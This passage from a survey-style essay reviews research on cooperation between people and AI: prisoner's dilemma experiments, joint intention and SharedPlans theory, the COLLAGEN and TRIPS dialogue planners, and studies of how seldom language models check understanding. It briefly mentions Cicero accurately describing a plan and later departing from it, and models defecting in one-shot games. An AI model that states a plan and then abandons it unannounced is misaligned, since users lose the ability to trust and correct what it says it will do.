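5. It adjusts its aspiration to the payoffs it has received, and starts again from the second step.

The messages therefore describe a plan that S# actually follows for several rounds at a time. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. The later paper *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that without messages, S# often fails to win people's cooperation but does much better with other machines like itself.

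Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, and many players couldn't tell S# from a person. Their result shows that a machine can use signals effectively, but leaves open whether people would respond to the same signals if they knew a machine was sending them. Anwar and Georgalos's participants knew their partner was a machine, and cooperation was still much higher with chat than without it.

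### The machine penalty

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues call the "machine penalty". It is clearest in one-round games without communication. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Making an AI look more trustworthy would do little to prevent this exploitation, because the people who exploited it already expected it to cooperate.

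Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) tested whether labelling a partner as human or machine affects cooperation. Thirty people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against what they believed were a human, a program with fixed rules and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, so differences in how the partners played are unlikely to explain the results. People cooperated more with the supposed human, made more friendly first moves towards it, and were more willing to accept its attempts to make up after a betrayal, though the sample is small.

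The penalty varies by culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people readily exploit an AI in some cultures but not in others.

Anwar and Georgalos write that the penalty disappears once people can communicate with the AI. They found no sign of a penalty with chat, but they can't show that chat removed it, because they had no treatment in which two people played without talking. The nearest comparison suggests there was no penalty even without chat. Cooperation was 49% with the AI, compared with 26% between people in Dvorak and Fehrler's study, although unreliable signals in that study made cooperation riskier.

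It is also unclear whether the people who defected without chat were exploiting the AI. By the calculation above, someone who thought the AI had less than a 27% chance of cooperating had good reason to defect. Someone who expected it to cooperate and hoped to take advantage would also have defected. Telling these motives apart would require measuring what people expected the AI to do.

### How far the AI's own cooperation goes

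GPT-5.2's behaviour in this experiment doesn't mean that it cooperates everywhere. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside other language models in four games where individual and joint interests conflict. No people took part, the models could not chat, and they were told to maximise their own points. Earlier research had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Tewolde and colleagues found that in games with one round, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

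They then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The last column shows the average payoff across all the games and models, scaled so that 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from universal cooperation.

| Change to the game | How it works | Progress towards full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no further consequences | 7% |
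| Reputation, longer record | New partner each round; players also see how past partners behaved with others | 23% |
| Reputation, shorter record | New partner each round; players see only that partner's own past games | 32% |
| Repetition | Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan known in advance | 70% |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

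In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition achieved 77%, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better than average. This fits its cooperative opening moves with people. It also suggests that the model opened cooperatively because there would be further rounds, and that it might well defect if there were only one. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different prompts and reasoning settings.

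The models handled reputation poorly in these games, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This matters for any AI agent that deals with one stranger after another, because a good record should earn cooperation. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

Models also differ in how they react to a defection. Akata and colleagues (2025, cited by Anwar and Georgalos) found GPT-4 unforgiving after a single defection, while other research cited by Tewolde and colleagues found earlier language models more forgiving than people. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 without chat punished for an average of 2.4 rounds, while people punished for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. In about six cases out of ten, GPT-5.2 kept defecting until the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos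 take this as another sign that language models are unforgiving.

GPT-5.2's long punishments in that treatment may not mean that it is slow to forgive. Tit-for-tat accounts for an estimated 90% of its play there, and a partner that follows tit-for-tat keeps punishing for as long as the other player keeps defecting. Since 40% of the people seem to have defected throughout, even a partner that forgave at once would be expected to have long punishments. A better test would be how often the AI returned to cooperation after the person had done so. When people could talk before every round, punishments averaged only 0.85 rounds.

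### Predictable, cooperative, exploitable

A partner can be predictable without being cooperative. Here, a partner is cooperative if it cooperates with someone who cooperates, and exploitable if the person can earn more by defecting, so a cooperative partner need not be exploitable. The table shows how many points a person can expect from three ways of playing against each of four simple rules, using the payoffs of the 2026 experiment.

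| Partner's rule | Always cooperate | Defect once, then always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 157 | 185 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 133 | 105 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 37 | 105 |
| Always defect | 0 | 17 | 85 |

All four partners are perfectly predictable to someone who knows their rules. The first three are cooperative, but only the first is exploitable. Telling people the rule helps the second and third partners, because people learn that defecting will lose them points. With the first partner, people learn that they can easily gain 35 points by defecting.

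Some small language models come close to that first row. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five of them play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 with changing partners, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner but were warier when they couldn't count on a shared future, cooperating 29% of the time with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and two other models stayed above 85%. The study ran each model only once per setting, and these models mostly met partners that also cooperated, so their high scores are weak evidence of how they would fare with someone trying to exploit them.

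GPT-5.2 was predictable and cooperative in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, and without chat it does not seem to have been exploitable. Against a partner playing tit-for-tat, the people who always defected could expect 105 points when they could have had 150, so trying to exploit the AI this way would have reduced their earnings.

With chat before every round, it is less certain that cooperating earns a person more than defecting, because GPT-5.2 did not carry out all its threats. Suppose a partner defects in reply to a fraction *r* of the person's defections and otherwise cooperates. A person who always defects then earns 37 points in the first round and an average of 37 − 20*r* in each of the four later rounds, for a total of 185 − 80*r*. That is more than the 150 points from cooperating if *r* is below about 44%. If GPT-5.2 punished only half of all defections, constant defection would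 earn 145 points, 5 fewer than cooperating.

Punishing every defection forever, as grim trigger does, would be safer against exploiters, but it heavily penalizes honest mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong button once and then cooperates can expect 133 points with a partner playing tit-for-tat, but 37 with one playing grim trigger. After a single chat, an estimated 47% of GPT-5.2's play follows tit-for-tat and 43% follows grim trigger. Players can't tell the two strategies apart before the first mistake unless the opening conversation covers what happens after one.

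## TRIPS and COLLAGEN: planning together through dialogue

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players had only two actions and needed to agree on little more than how to choose between them. Most joint work needs a plan with many steps, which the partners fill in and revise as they go. In the 1990s, James Allen's group at the University of Rochester began building systems that made such plans with a person through conversation, first TRAINS and then TRIPS. COLLAGEN, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, was a toolkit for building similar assistants. This work drew on theories about what two parties need in order to act together.

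### Why two private intentions are not enough

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains the problem with an example of two drivers. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. Some philosophers, and the first version of the SharedPlans theory described below, defined joint intention in roughly this way.

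The arrangement fails if either driver learns something privately. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he must give up the goal of leading B there and is free to speed away. If B recognises the road, he has what he wanted and can pull over without considering A.

It can also fail when neither driver has learned anything of the kind. Suppose B has car trouble and needs to pull over. A may take this to mean that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A would stop, B may not know that and may keep driving a faulty car for fear of losing his guide. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules without forming a team. A convoy needs more, such as an understanding that B will signal when he knows the way and that A will otherwise assume he is still following.

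### The duty to tell a partner

Levesque and colleagues first define one person's commitment to a goal. A committed person believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting to until they believe that it has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

Extending this definition to two people by replacing belief with mutual belief works only if neither partner can learn anything alone. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The partners would share the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved, impossible or pointless. But if A alone discovers that the goal is impossible, he has to drop it at once, and the partners no longer share it even though they have not yet reached that mutual belief.

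Levesque and colleagues solve this by relaxing what each partner must keep wanting. Until they mutually believe that the matter is settled, each partner must be in one of three states:

- They still want to achieve the goal.
- They believe it has been achieved, and want to make this mutually known.
- They believe it is impossible, and want to make this mutually known.

A partner who privately discovers that the shared goal has been achieved or is impossible thus replaces that goal with the goal of telling the other partner. *Cooperation, dialogue and ethics* (Allwood, Traum and Jokinen, 2000) describes a version of the theory in which the same duty applies when the goal is no longer relevant. An assistant booking a train to a meeting should therefore tell the user when it has the ticket, when it finds no seats left, and when it learns that the meeting has been cancelled.

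Under this definition, people remain committed if they only suspect that a partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues think the duty to tell also explains why contracts normally specify something concrete to deliver, since the other party must be able to see that what was agreed has been done. They also explain words such as "OK" and "uh-huh" as attempts to maintain mutual belief.

The theory assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. An assistant may not be able to do this while its user is asleep or offline, and the theory doesn't cover what the assistant should do in the meantime.

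Allwood and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Under this theory, someone who only pretends to join a team owes the partner nothing, because the two never had a joint intention. A Diplomacy player who fakes an alliance, for example, would have no duty to warn the victim. Allwood and colleagues argue that the duty to tell comes from consideration for the partner rather than from commitment to the goal. An agent built on their view would warn a person who was wasting time even if it had never shared the person's goal.

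### SharedPlans and Bratman's conditions

Joint intention theory explains how partners maintain a goal, but not how they work out a plan for reaching it. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner addressed planning in their SharedPlans theory of 1990, which Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, revised and extended. In the revised version, a group with a collaborative plan meets four conditions:

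1. The members mutually believe in a recipe, a set of steps for carrying out the action, which may be incomplete.
2. Each member intends that the group carry out the whole action.
3. Each member intends that the others succeed in their steps.
4. For each step, one member has an individual plan or several members have a collaborative one.

Grosz and Kraus illustrate this with Kate and Dan, who agree to cook dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. They must both know how they will make the dessert, but Kate doesn't need to know Dan's lasagna recipe. They must also avoid conflicts, such as both needing the same pan at once. If Kate cared only about her appetizer, she could take the pan, but she also intends that Dan succeed, so she has a reason to look out for such conflicts and discuss them with him.

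The 1990 version did not properly account for this commitment to a partner's success. It also covered only activities that split directly into actions each done by one person, so it could not handle a dinner in which two people make the dessert together.

Any part of the plan may be missing at first. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or she and her partner may not have decided who will do a step. When Kate buys a bicycle in a box, she knows only that the assembly instructions are inside. This can still count as a partial plan because she knows how to find out the rest. Partners can also contract out a step, such as having someone else make the dessert.

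Michael Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity has three main conditions. The participants must respond to each other's intentions and actions, be committed to the joint activity, and be committed to supporting each other's efforts. The account includes his requirement that their sub-plans mesh, illustrated earlier by the two house painters. Grosz and Kraus claim that their theory has all the features Bratman requires. The second and third conditions of their theory correspond closely to his two commitments, and Kate's concern about the pan is an attempt to make sub-plans mesh.

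### Utterances as actions

To use these ideas in a program, designers needed to connect sentences to plans. Mannekote explains that plan-based dialogue systems treat each dialogue act, such as asking, proposing or accepting, as an action. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The system searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal.

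Suppose an agent has to book a room but doesn't know the date. Knowing the date is a precondition of booking and an expected effect of asking the user. The agent can therefore plan a question the same way it plans a booking.

Plan recognition works in the opposite direction, from actions to the goals behind them. If a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves, a clerk can infer that the passenger wants to catch it, and can then mention the platform too. But the number of possible plans can become far too large to search.

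Rich, Sidner and Lesh (2000), in *COLLAGEN*, used the conversation to narrow the search for a user's plan to a manageable size. Suppose Kate is working on the appetizer and fries a chopped onion. She could be making soup, an omelette or a sauce for the main course. COLLAGEN would consider only plans for the current topic, so it would rule out the sauce. It would then wait for her next action or ask which dish she was making. If she added eggs, it would add the omelette recipe to the shared plan. Without plan recognition, users had to announce each goal before they took a step towards it.

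### A COLLAGEN conversation step by step

COLLAGEN keeps a plan tree, which breaks each goal into smaller steps, and a focus stack, which records what the conversation is about. The current topic is on top of the stack, and the larger goals it serves are below it. When the partners finish a topic, they return to the one beneath it.

In one of Rich and colleagues' examples, an agent helps a user record a television programme. The recipe has three steps: show the recording schedule, add the programme, and report any conflict. The table shows how the shared state changes during the conversation. Rich and colleagues give the complete state after the third event, and most of the other entries follow from their rules.

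| Event | Focus stack, current topic first | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks to record a programme | Record a programme | Three steps, none completed |
| 2. The agent displays the schedule | Show the schedule; record a programme | First step completed |
| 3. The agent says that this is the schedule | Show the schedule; record a programme | No change |
| 4. The user says OK | Show the schedule, ready to be dropped; record a programme | No change |
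| 5. The agent asks which programme to record | Identify the programme; record a programme | Second step still lacks a programme |
| 6. The user names *The X-Files* | Identify the programme, now completed; record a programme | Next step is to add *The X-Files* |

The schedule stays on the stack after the agent has displayed it, because the user may still want to talk about it. The agent's question in the fifth row comes from an agenda rather than a script. COLLAGEN produces this agenda after every event, as a ranked list of things the agent could say or do to advance the current goal. An utterance can advance the goal by achieving it or one of its steps, choosing a recipe, settling who will do something, or supplying a missing detail. Here the agent could not add a programme without knowing which one, so this question came first on the agenda.

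Some COLLAGEN assistants used speech. Others showed the user a menu of possible utterances taken from the same agenda, so they did not have to interpret free text.

The stored plan also lets an agent answer questions about the work. Rich and colleagues wanted a "What should I do next?" button to become as standard as the undo button. In another of their examples, a user of a design program goes to lunch partway through a task, then comes back and asks where they are in the task. The agent names the current step and the larger task it belongs to.

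### Negotiating the plan in TRIPS

One version of TRIPS helped a user plan the evacuation of a fictitious island. Allen's group developed a general model of such conversations, called collaborative problem solving. *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving* (Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson, 2003) defines what a speaker intends to communicate as an attempt to change a problem-solving state that both partners share.

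*Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving* (2026), a retrospective on the model, distinguishes the problem-solving state, the negotiation over changes to it, and the speech acts the partners use to negotiate. The state includes shared goals, resources and the situation.

Suppose the user asks, "Could we send the helicopter to the northern village?" The speech act is a question, but it serves as a proposal in the negotiation. If the system accepts, the partners add the assignment to their shared plan. If the system answers that the helicopter is already carrying hospital patients, the plan stays the same, but both partners now know about the obstacle. The user can then propose a truck, or another way to move the patients. A program that treated the question as a command would have changed the plan before anyone noticed the conflict.

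Most earlier plan-based models covered either making a plan or carrying it out, and assumed that the partners already had a goal. Allen's group wanted one model for choosing goals, planning, acting and replanning. People planning an evacuation have to do all of these, because a road can flood after everyone has agreed to use it.

COLLAGEN was less advanced in this respect. Its users could steer the plan but had few ways to argue about it with the agent. In 2000, Rich and colleagues were only beginning to work out how the user and the agent could discuss their reasons when one rejected the other's proposal.

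### From prototypes to new domains

Rich and colleagues describe four prototypes: the video recorder assistant, an agent for the design program mentioned above, an agent for programming a home thermostat, and a tutor that taught people to operate a gas turbine. The tutor walked a student through each new task, then told them to take over the next time and helped only when asked. The article includes transcripts but doesn't compare people working with and without the agents, so it shows that the method worked but not how much it helped.

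Mannekote mentions two other planning systems with more practical uses. MAPGEN supported ground operations for a NASA Mars rover, and SIADEX helped coordinate forest firefighting. Both worked in specialised fields where developers could describe the available actions and resources in advance.

The main limitation of this approach was that a COLLAGEN developer had to write a library of recipes for each application and connect the agent to the application's controls. All four prototypes also needed some extra code, several pages in at least one case. Writing recipes is manageable for recording a programme, which has few steps, but nobody could write them for everything a person might want when planning a wedding. TRIPS and its successors had the same difficulty. *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving* acknowledges that although the model was meant to be general, each system in practice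 used a version built for its own domain.

Language was also an obstacle, because COLLAGEN could interpret an utterance only after another component had translated it into an artificial language. In 2018, Allen's model became the basis for Cogent, a reusable system with general components for language processing and dialogue. Developers still had to add the knowledge for each domain.

General rules for collaboration could also be wrong for a particular task. COLLAGEN's default agent performed the next step itself whenever it could, which is convenient when someone wants to set a clock but unhelpful when they want to learn how to do it.

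### Combining a language model with a planner

Language models remove much of this work because they can interpret ordinary sentences and suggest steps for tasks nobody has modelled. Some researchers now use them to handle language but keep a separate planner to make decisions. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026) tested this combination in a version of Overcooked where new orders arrive during the game and players can talk.

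The agent assigns a probability to each way of dividing the tasks. It updates these probabilities according to what the players do and say:

P(division | history) ∝ P(division) × P(actions | division) × P(words | division)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent scales the results to add up to 1. The language model supplies the last term by estimating how likely the players are to use those words under each division.

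Suppose there are two orders, a salad and a burger. The partner's movements so far fit both, and the agent thinks the partner is equally likely to be making either. The partner then says, "I've got the salad." If the language model gives these words a probability of 0.09 when the partner is making the salad and 0.01 when it is making the burger, the probability that the partner is making the salad rises from 50% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 90%.

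The agent speaks when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is high enough. Entropy is greatest when all divisions are equally likely. In the example, it falls to about 47% of its maximum after the partner speaks, so an agent with a threshold of 80% would speak before hearing from the partner but not afterwards.

When agents could see all the objects in the kitchen, talking made little difference, because they could infer each other's tasks from their actions. When they could see only part of the kitchen, agents that could not communicate took 58.5% longer on average. A plain language model that chose its actions directly did not complete the orders in any of the tests.

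These results support the hybrid only within narrow limits. Groholski and colleagues tested two kitchen layouts and ran each setup six times. Agents could send messages about who was doing what, but they could not ask questions, repair misunderstandings or negotiate as in TRIPS. We also can't tell from one failed language-model agent what the strongest models could do with better instructions. Like COLLAGEN, the hybrid keeps an explicit record, but one that holds the agent's own beliefs about who is doing what and about the parts of the kitchen it cannot see.

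### Does the shared plan need to be explicit?

A language model can also keep a plan implicitly, by working out what to do next from the conversation so far. An explicit plan is a separate record of goals, steps and responsibilities that both partners can inspect.

The main argument for an explicit plan is that people can check and correct it before the agent acts. Suppose an assistant is organising a conference and the user moves it by a week. If the plan records which steps depend on the date, a program can find every booking that needs to change. A language model without such a record might change the venue booking but not the catering. Programs can also use an explicit plan to spot mistakes. In Rich and colleagues' thermostat example, the user selects the bathroom but the agent sets the temperature in the bedroom. This is probably a misprint, but a program that had recorded "bathroom"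 in the plan could catch the same mistake automatically.

A plan that the user can inspect would also help with the weak collaboration that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, in which people have to discover an assistant's missing assumptions themselves. If the assistant works for hours while the user is away, they can both use the plan to resume working together when the user returns.

One argument for an implicit plan is flexibility. A fixed set of recipes cannot cover every turn a conversation might take, while a language model can change direction without a developer adding a new recipe. Maintaining a detailed plan also takes the user's time, and for a short task, the conversation may be enough of a record. The SharedPlans theory doesn't require a written plan either. Grosz and Kraus define plans in terms of beliefs and intentions, and they meant their formal definitions to guide the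 design of agents, not to be run as a program. Kate and Dan can share a plan for dinner without writing anything down, so a language model that reliably behaved as they do might not need a separate record.

A language model can also write out its plan when asked, which could offer the advantages of both approaches, but the written plan is useful only if it controls what the agent does. COLLAGEN chooses its agenda from the same plan it uses to answer the user's questions, so correcting that plan affects the agent's next step. A language model may write a sensible list and then depart from it, much as Cicero could accurately describe its plan and later change it. Developers can test this by changing a step in the list and checking whether the agent's actions change.

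An implicit plan is probably enough for a short task where the user sees each result and can easily undo it. An explicit plan is more valuable when the work is long, hard to reverse or partly hidden from the user. Groholski and colleagues found that talking helped mainly when agents could not see everything, which is consistent with this, but they tested the value of communication, not of explicit plans. None of the works discussed here compares how well people work with the same language model with and without an editable plan.

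A language model could also draft the recipes that COLLAGEN's developers had to write by hand, while a planner tracks the steps and the user approves changes. This would make explicit plans possible for many more tasks, but developers would lose the chance to check each recipe as they write it. If the model left out a necessary step and the user didn't notice, the planner would carry out the incomplete plan.

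## Tests of common ground: checking that both sides mean the same thing

A plan that both partners can read is of little use if they interpret it differently. TRIPS and COLLAGEN treated each utterance as a step in the joint work, but a step succeeds only if the listener understands it as the speaker meant it. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-authors studied how people in conversation make sure they have understood each other. Researchers now use their theory to test whether language models do anything similar.

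### How people establish that they understand each other

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of checking that both sides mean the same thing "grounding". In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Alan had said the whole question at first, but he had not succeeded in asking it because Barbara was unsure what he had said.

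A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence that they understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the partner has understood well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this standard the grounding criterion.

People look for positive evidence of understanding, not just an absence of complaints. Continued attention provides some, and so does an acknowledgement such as "uh huh". A fitting next turn is usually better, because it shows how the listener took the last one. When Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, Chico asks where, which shows that he has misunderstood "meet". A next turn also accepts the last contribution while starting a new one, so the conversation can move on without every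 "uh huh" needing an "uh huh" in reply.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who is meeting Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the arrangement.

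The partners also share the work. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) explains how a speaker offers a description of an object and the pair then repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. Both try to keep their joint effort low, not just the speaker's. A speaker who can't find the perfect description of an odd shape may offer a rough one in a questioning tone, because letting the partner object takes less work than continuing to search.

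*Revisiting Human-Agent Communication* (Kopp and Krämer, 2021) cites a study of 12 languages in which people started such a repair about every 1.4 minutes. They also tended to ask the most specific question they could, rather than "Huh?", which is easier to say but leaves the partner to work out what went wrong.

### A meeting at 2 PM

*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026; short paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference) gives an example of failed grounding. Two AI agents are arranging a meeting. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM", the other replies "Confirmed", and both wrongly assume they are in the same time zone.

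Suppose the first agent works for someone in London and the second for someone in New York. New York is normally five hours behind London, so the two people turn up five hours apart. "Schedule it for 2 PM" was the presentation and "Confirmed" was the acceptance, but the acceptance was poor evidence that both agents meant the same time, because the second agent would have sent the same reply either way. Replying "2 PM, confirmed" would have been no better, since repeating the words catches a mishearing but not a difference in meaning.

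A clarifying question, such as "Is that London or New York time?", would have caught the mistake, but the second agent would ask it only if it suspected that the time was ambiguous. It could also have accepted by replying "Booked for 2 PM New York time", which is more explicit than the first agent's wording. The first agent could then have objected, even though the second had suspected nothing. An assistant that always gives times with their zone and amounts with their currency can expose misunderstandings it doesn't suspect.

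İnan and colleagues want agents to treat asking as an action a planner can choose, as older plan-based systems did. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The example involves two AI agents, but an assistant that confirms a user's "2 PM" can fail in the same way.

### How seldom language models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often a language model used grounding acts where people did. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation. For each of that person's messages, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions.

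The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second. Listeners ask clarifying questions to check what their partner meant. They ask follow-up questions to learn more, which implies that they have understood so far.

| Conversation | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
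| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Requests for donations | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, GPT-3.5 used these acts 77.5% less often than people did. The study probably overstates the gap in acknowledgements, because it counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. It did not count a reply that began with "I understand" and then gave advice.

GPT-3.5 also used grounding acts in different places than people did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, its follow-up questions and acknowledgements scored about 11 against the human ones, and its clarifying questions scored almost 0. Two people compared with each other on the emotional-support conversations scored about 37.5. Because people don't agree closely on when to ask either, a test that treats one person's choice as the right answer will be too strict.

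### Failures in real conversations

GPT-3.5 was filling in for someone in conversations between people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead studied people talking to an AI for their own purposes. It analysed logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

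Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to the AI systems but in only 3% of their messages to a human assistant. Many also gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions reopened a request from the previous half hour.

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. Both figures compare AI assistants with the users in the same conversations, who have a different role. The gap in clarification disappears when AI assistants are compared with human assistants, since both clarified in about 2% of their turns. Role explains less of the difference in follow-up questions, since users asked 15.6 times as many as AI assistants but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants.

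The AI systems also wrote much more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The conversations covered different tasks, so any direct comparison is rough. The stronger sign of trouble is how often users had to correct the assistant afterwards, since a low rate of clarification is not a fault in itself.

The 2025 study found that models acknowledge too much, while the 2023 study found that they acknowledge too little. The findings differ mostly because the 2025 study defined acknowledgment more broadly, also counting replies that repeat part of the request, such as "I can help you write a story". Like "2 PM, confirmed", such a reply shows that the model received the words but not how it interpreted them.

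Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages signalled a failure to understand, but after one such message, the next had a 30% chance of signalling another. One failure may cause another, or some requests may be difficult throughout, but these explanations can't be distinguished from the logs.

### Rifts: a benchmark where asking can be wrong

An assistant that questions everything would be as tiresome as one that never asks, so Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark that penalises both. Rifts contains 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. The researchers trained a forecasting model to predict from the request alone how the user would carry on after the assistant's reply, whatever that reply was. They then sorted the requests by this forecast:

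- If the user would probably have to repair or clarify something, the assistant should ask a clarifying question. "I need to remove a heart" is an example.
- If the user would probably build on the answer, as with naming a blog, it should ask a follow-up question.
- If neither is likely, as with converting one data type to another in a programming language, it should just answer. A question here counts as an error.

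GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and the other models tested averaged 23%. A model that never asked a question would score about 25%, because about a quarter of the requests need none. The models responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question but to only 2% of those that needed one. Reasoning before answering did not help o3-mini, which scored 25.3%. A small Llama model scored 54.5% when the forecaster told it when to ask and what kind of question to use.

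Some of that improvement is circular, because the same kind of forecaster produced both the advice and the answer key. The forecaster is also weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the researchers kept only correct forecasts that it made with high confidence. Some answers in the key are debatable. For example, the key lists "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request the assistant should clarify before answering, but many people would rather see the common causes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

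### Why models answer first

Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the 2023 gap to training. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and tested it along the way. In the first stage, the model imitated example answers, which did not change how well its grounding acts matched people's. In the second, preference training, it learned to favour the better-rated of two answers. The match worsened as this stage went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts.

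The preference data discouraged questions, which appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. After preference training, Mistral's follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. In a second set of models, trained on human feedback, grounding acts became less frequent overall.

Ratings of single answers make this outcome likely. Suppose a user writes "write me a resume". One answer asks what jobs the user has had, and the other is a polished draft full of invented details. A rater who sees only this exchange will tend to prefer the draft, because the question pays off one turn later. (CollabLLM and AssistanceZero, two later projects, try to change the training itself.)

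Preference training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to the 2025 study, even models without instruction training tend to follow instructions, probably because their training text contains many instructions followed by answers.

### A puzzle that neither partner can solve alone

Counting a model's questions shows whether it behaves as if it were building common ground, but not whether it builds any. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) therefore uses a task that can't be completed without common ground. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and has to describe each piece and its position to a Worker, who can't see the target and has 24 pieces to choose from, many of them similar. After a practice round there are four puzzles, all using the same four pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that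 agrees on names for them early should need less and less talk.

Forty people each played a puzzle game with GPT-4.1 by text, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress. These pairs produced significantly more exact copies of the target (*p* < 0.001), since the Helper could see a mistake without asking. Neither group improved from one puzzle to the next.

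Earlier studies of human pairs found that people talk more when they lose the shared view, because they have to ask about and confirm what they could previously see. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about the same number of words with and without the view, and they made fewer clarifications and repairs without it, even though they needed them more. Two of the conversation logs may show why. In one, the person placed a piece and asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. In the other, the person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

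People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would soon have said "the checkerboard". Some people without the shared view began using the identification numbers that the model gave the pieces, even though they had to remember which number meant which piece.

Each combination of role and view had only ten participants. The study also had no human pairs of its own, so its comparison with people relies on earlier experiments, some of them spoken. The participants may also have contributed to the grounding failures. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

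Evidence is mixed on whether models can settle on shared names for things. In referential communication tasks, one partner describes an object so that the other can pick it out. Poelitz and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Jones and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, as showing that people and AI systems can converge on the same expressions. But İnan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Imai and colleagues in which vision-language models, which process images and text, did not show grounding behaviour.

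These findings may be compatible, because a model can use its partner's words by repeating earlier parts of the conversation, without tracking what those words refer to. Poelitz and colleagues make this point to argue for tasks like theirs, where the right words do not help if the wrong piece goes on the board.

### Able alone, worse together

In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson and colleagues showed that models that do well on a task alone can do worse when they have to collaborate on a shared version of it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the difficulty arises when models have to exchange partial information, align their representations of a problem and develop a solution together.

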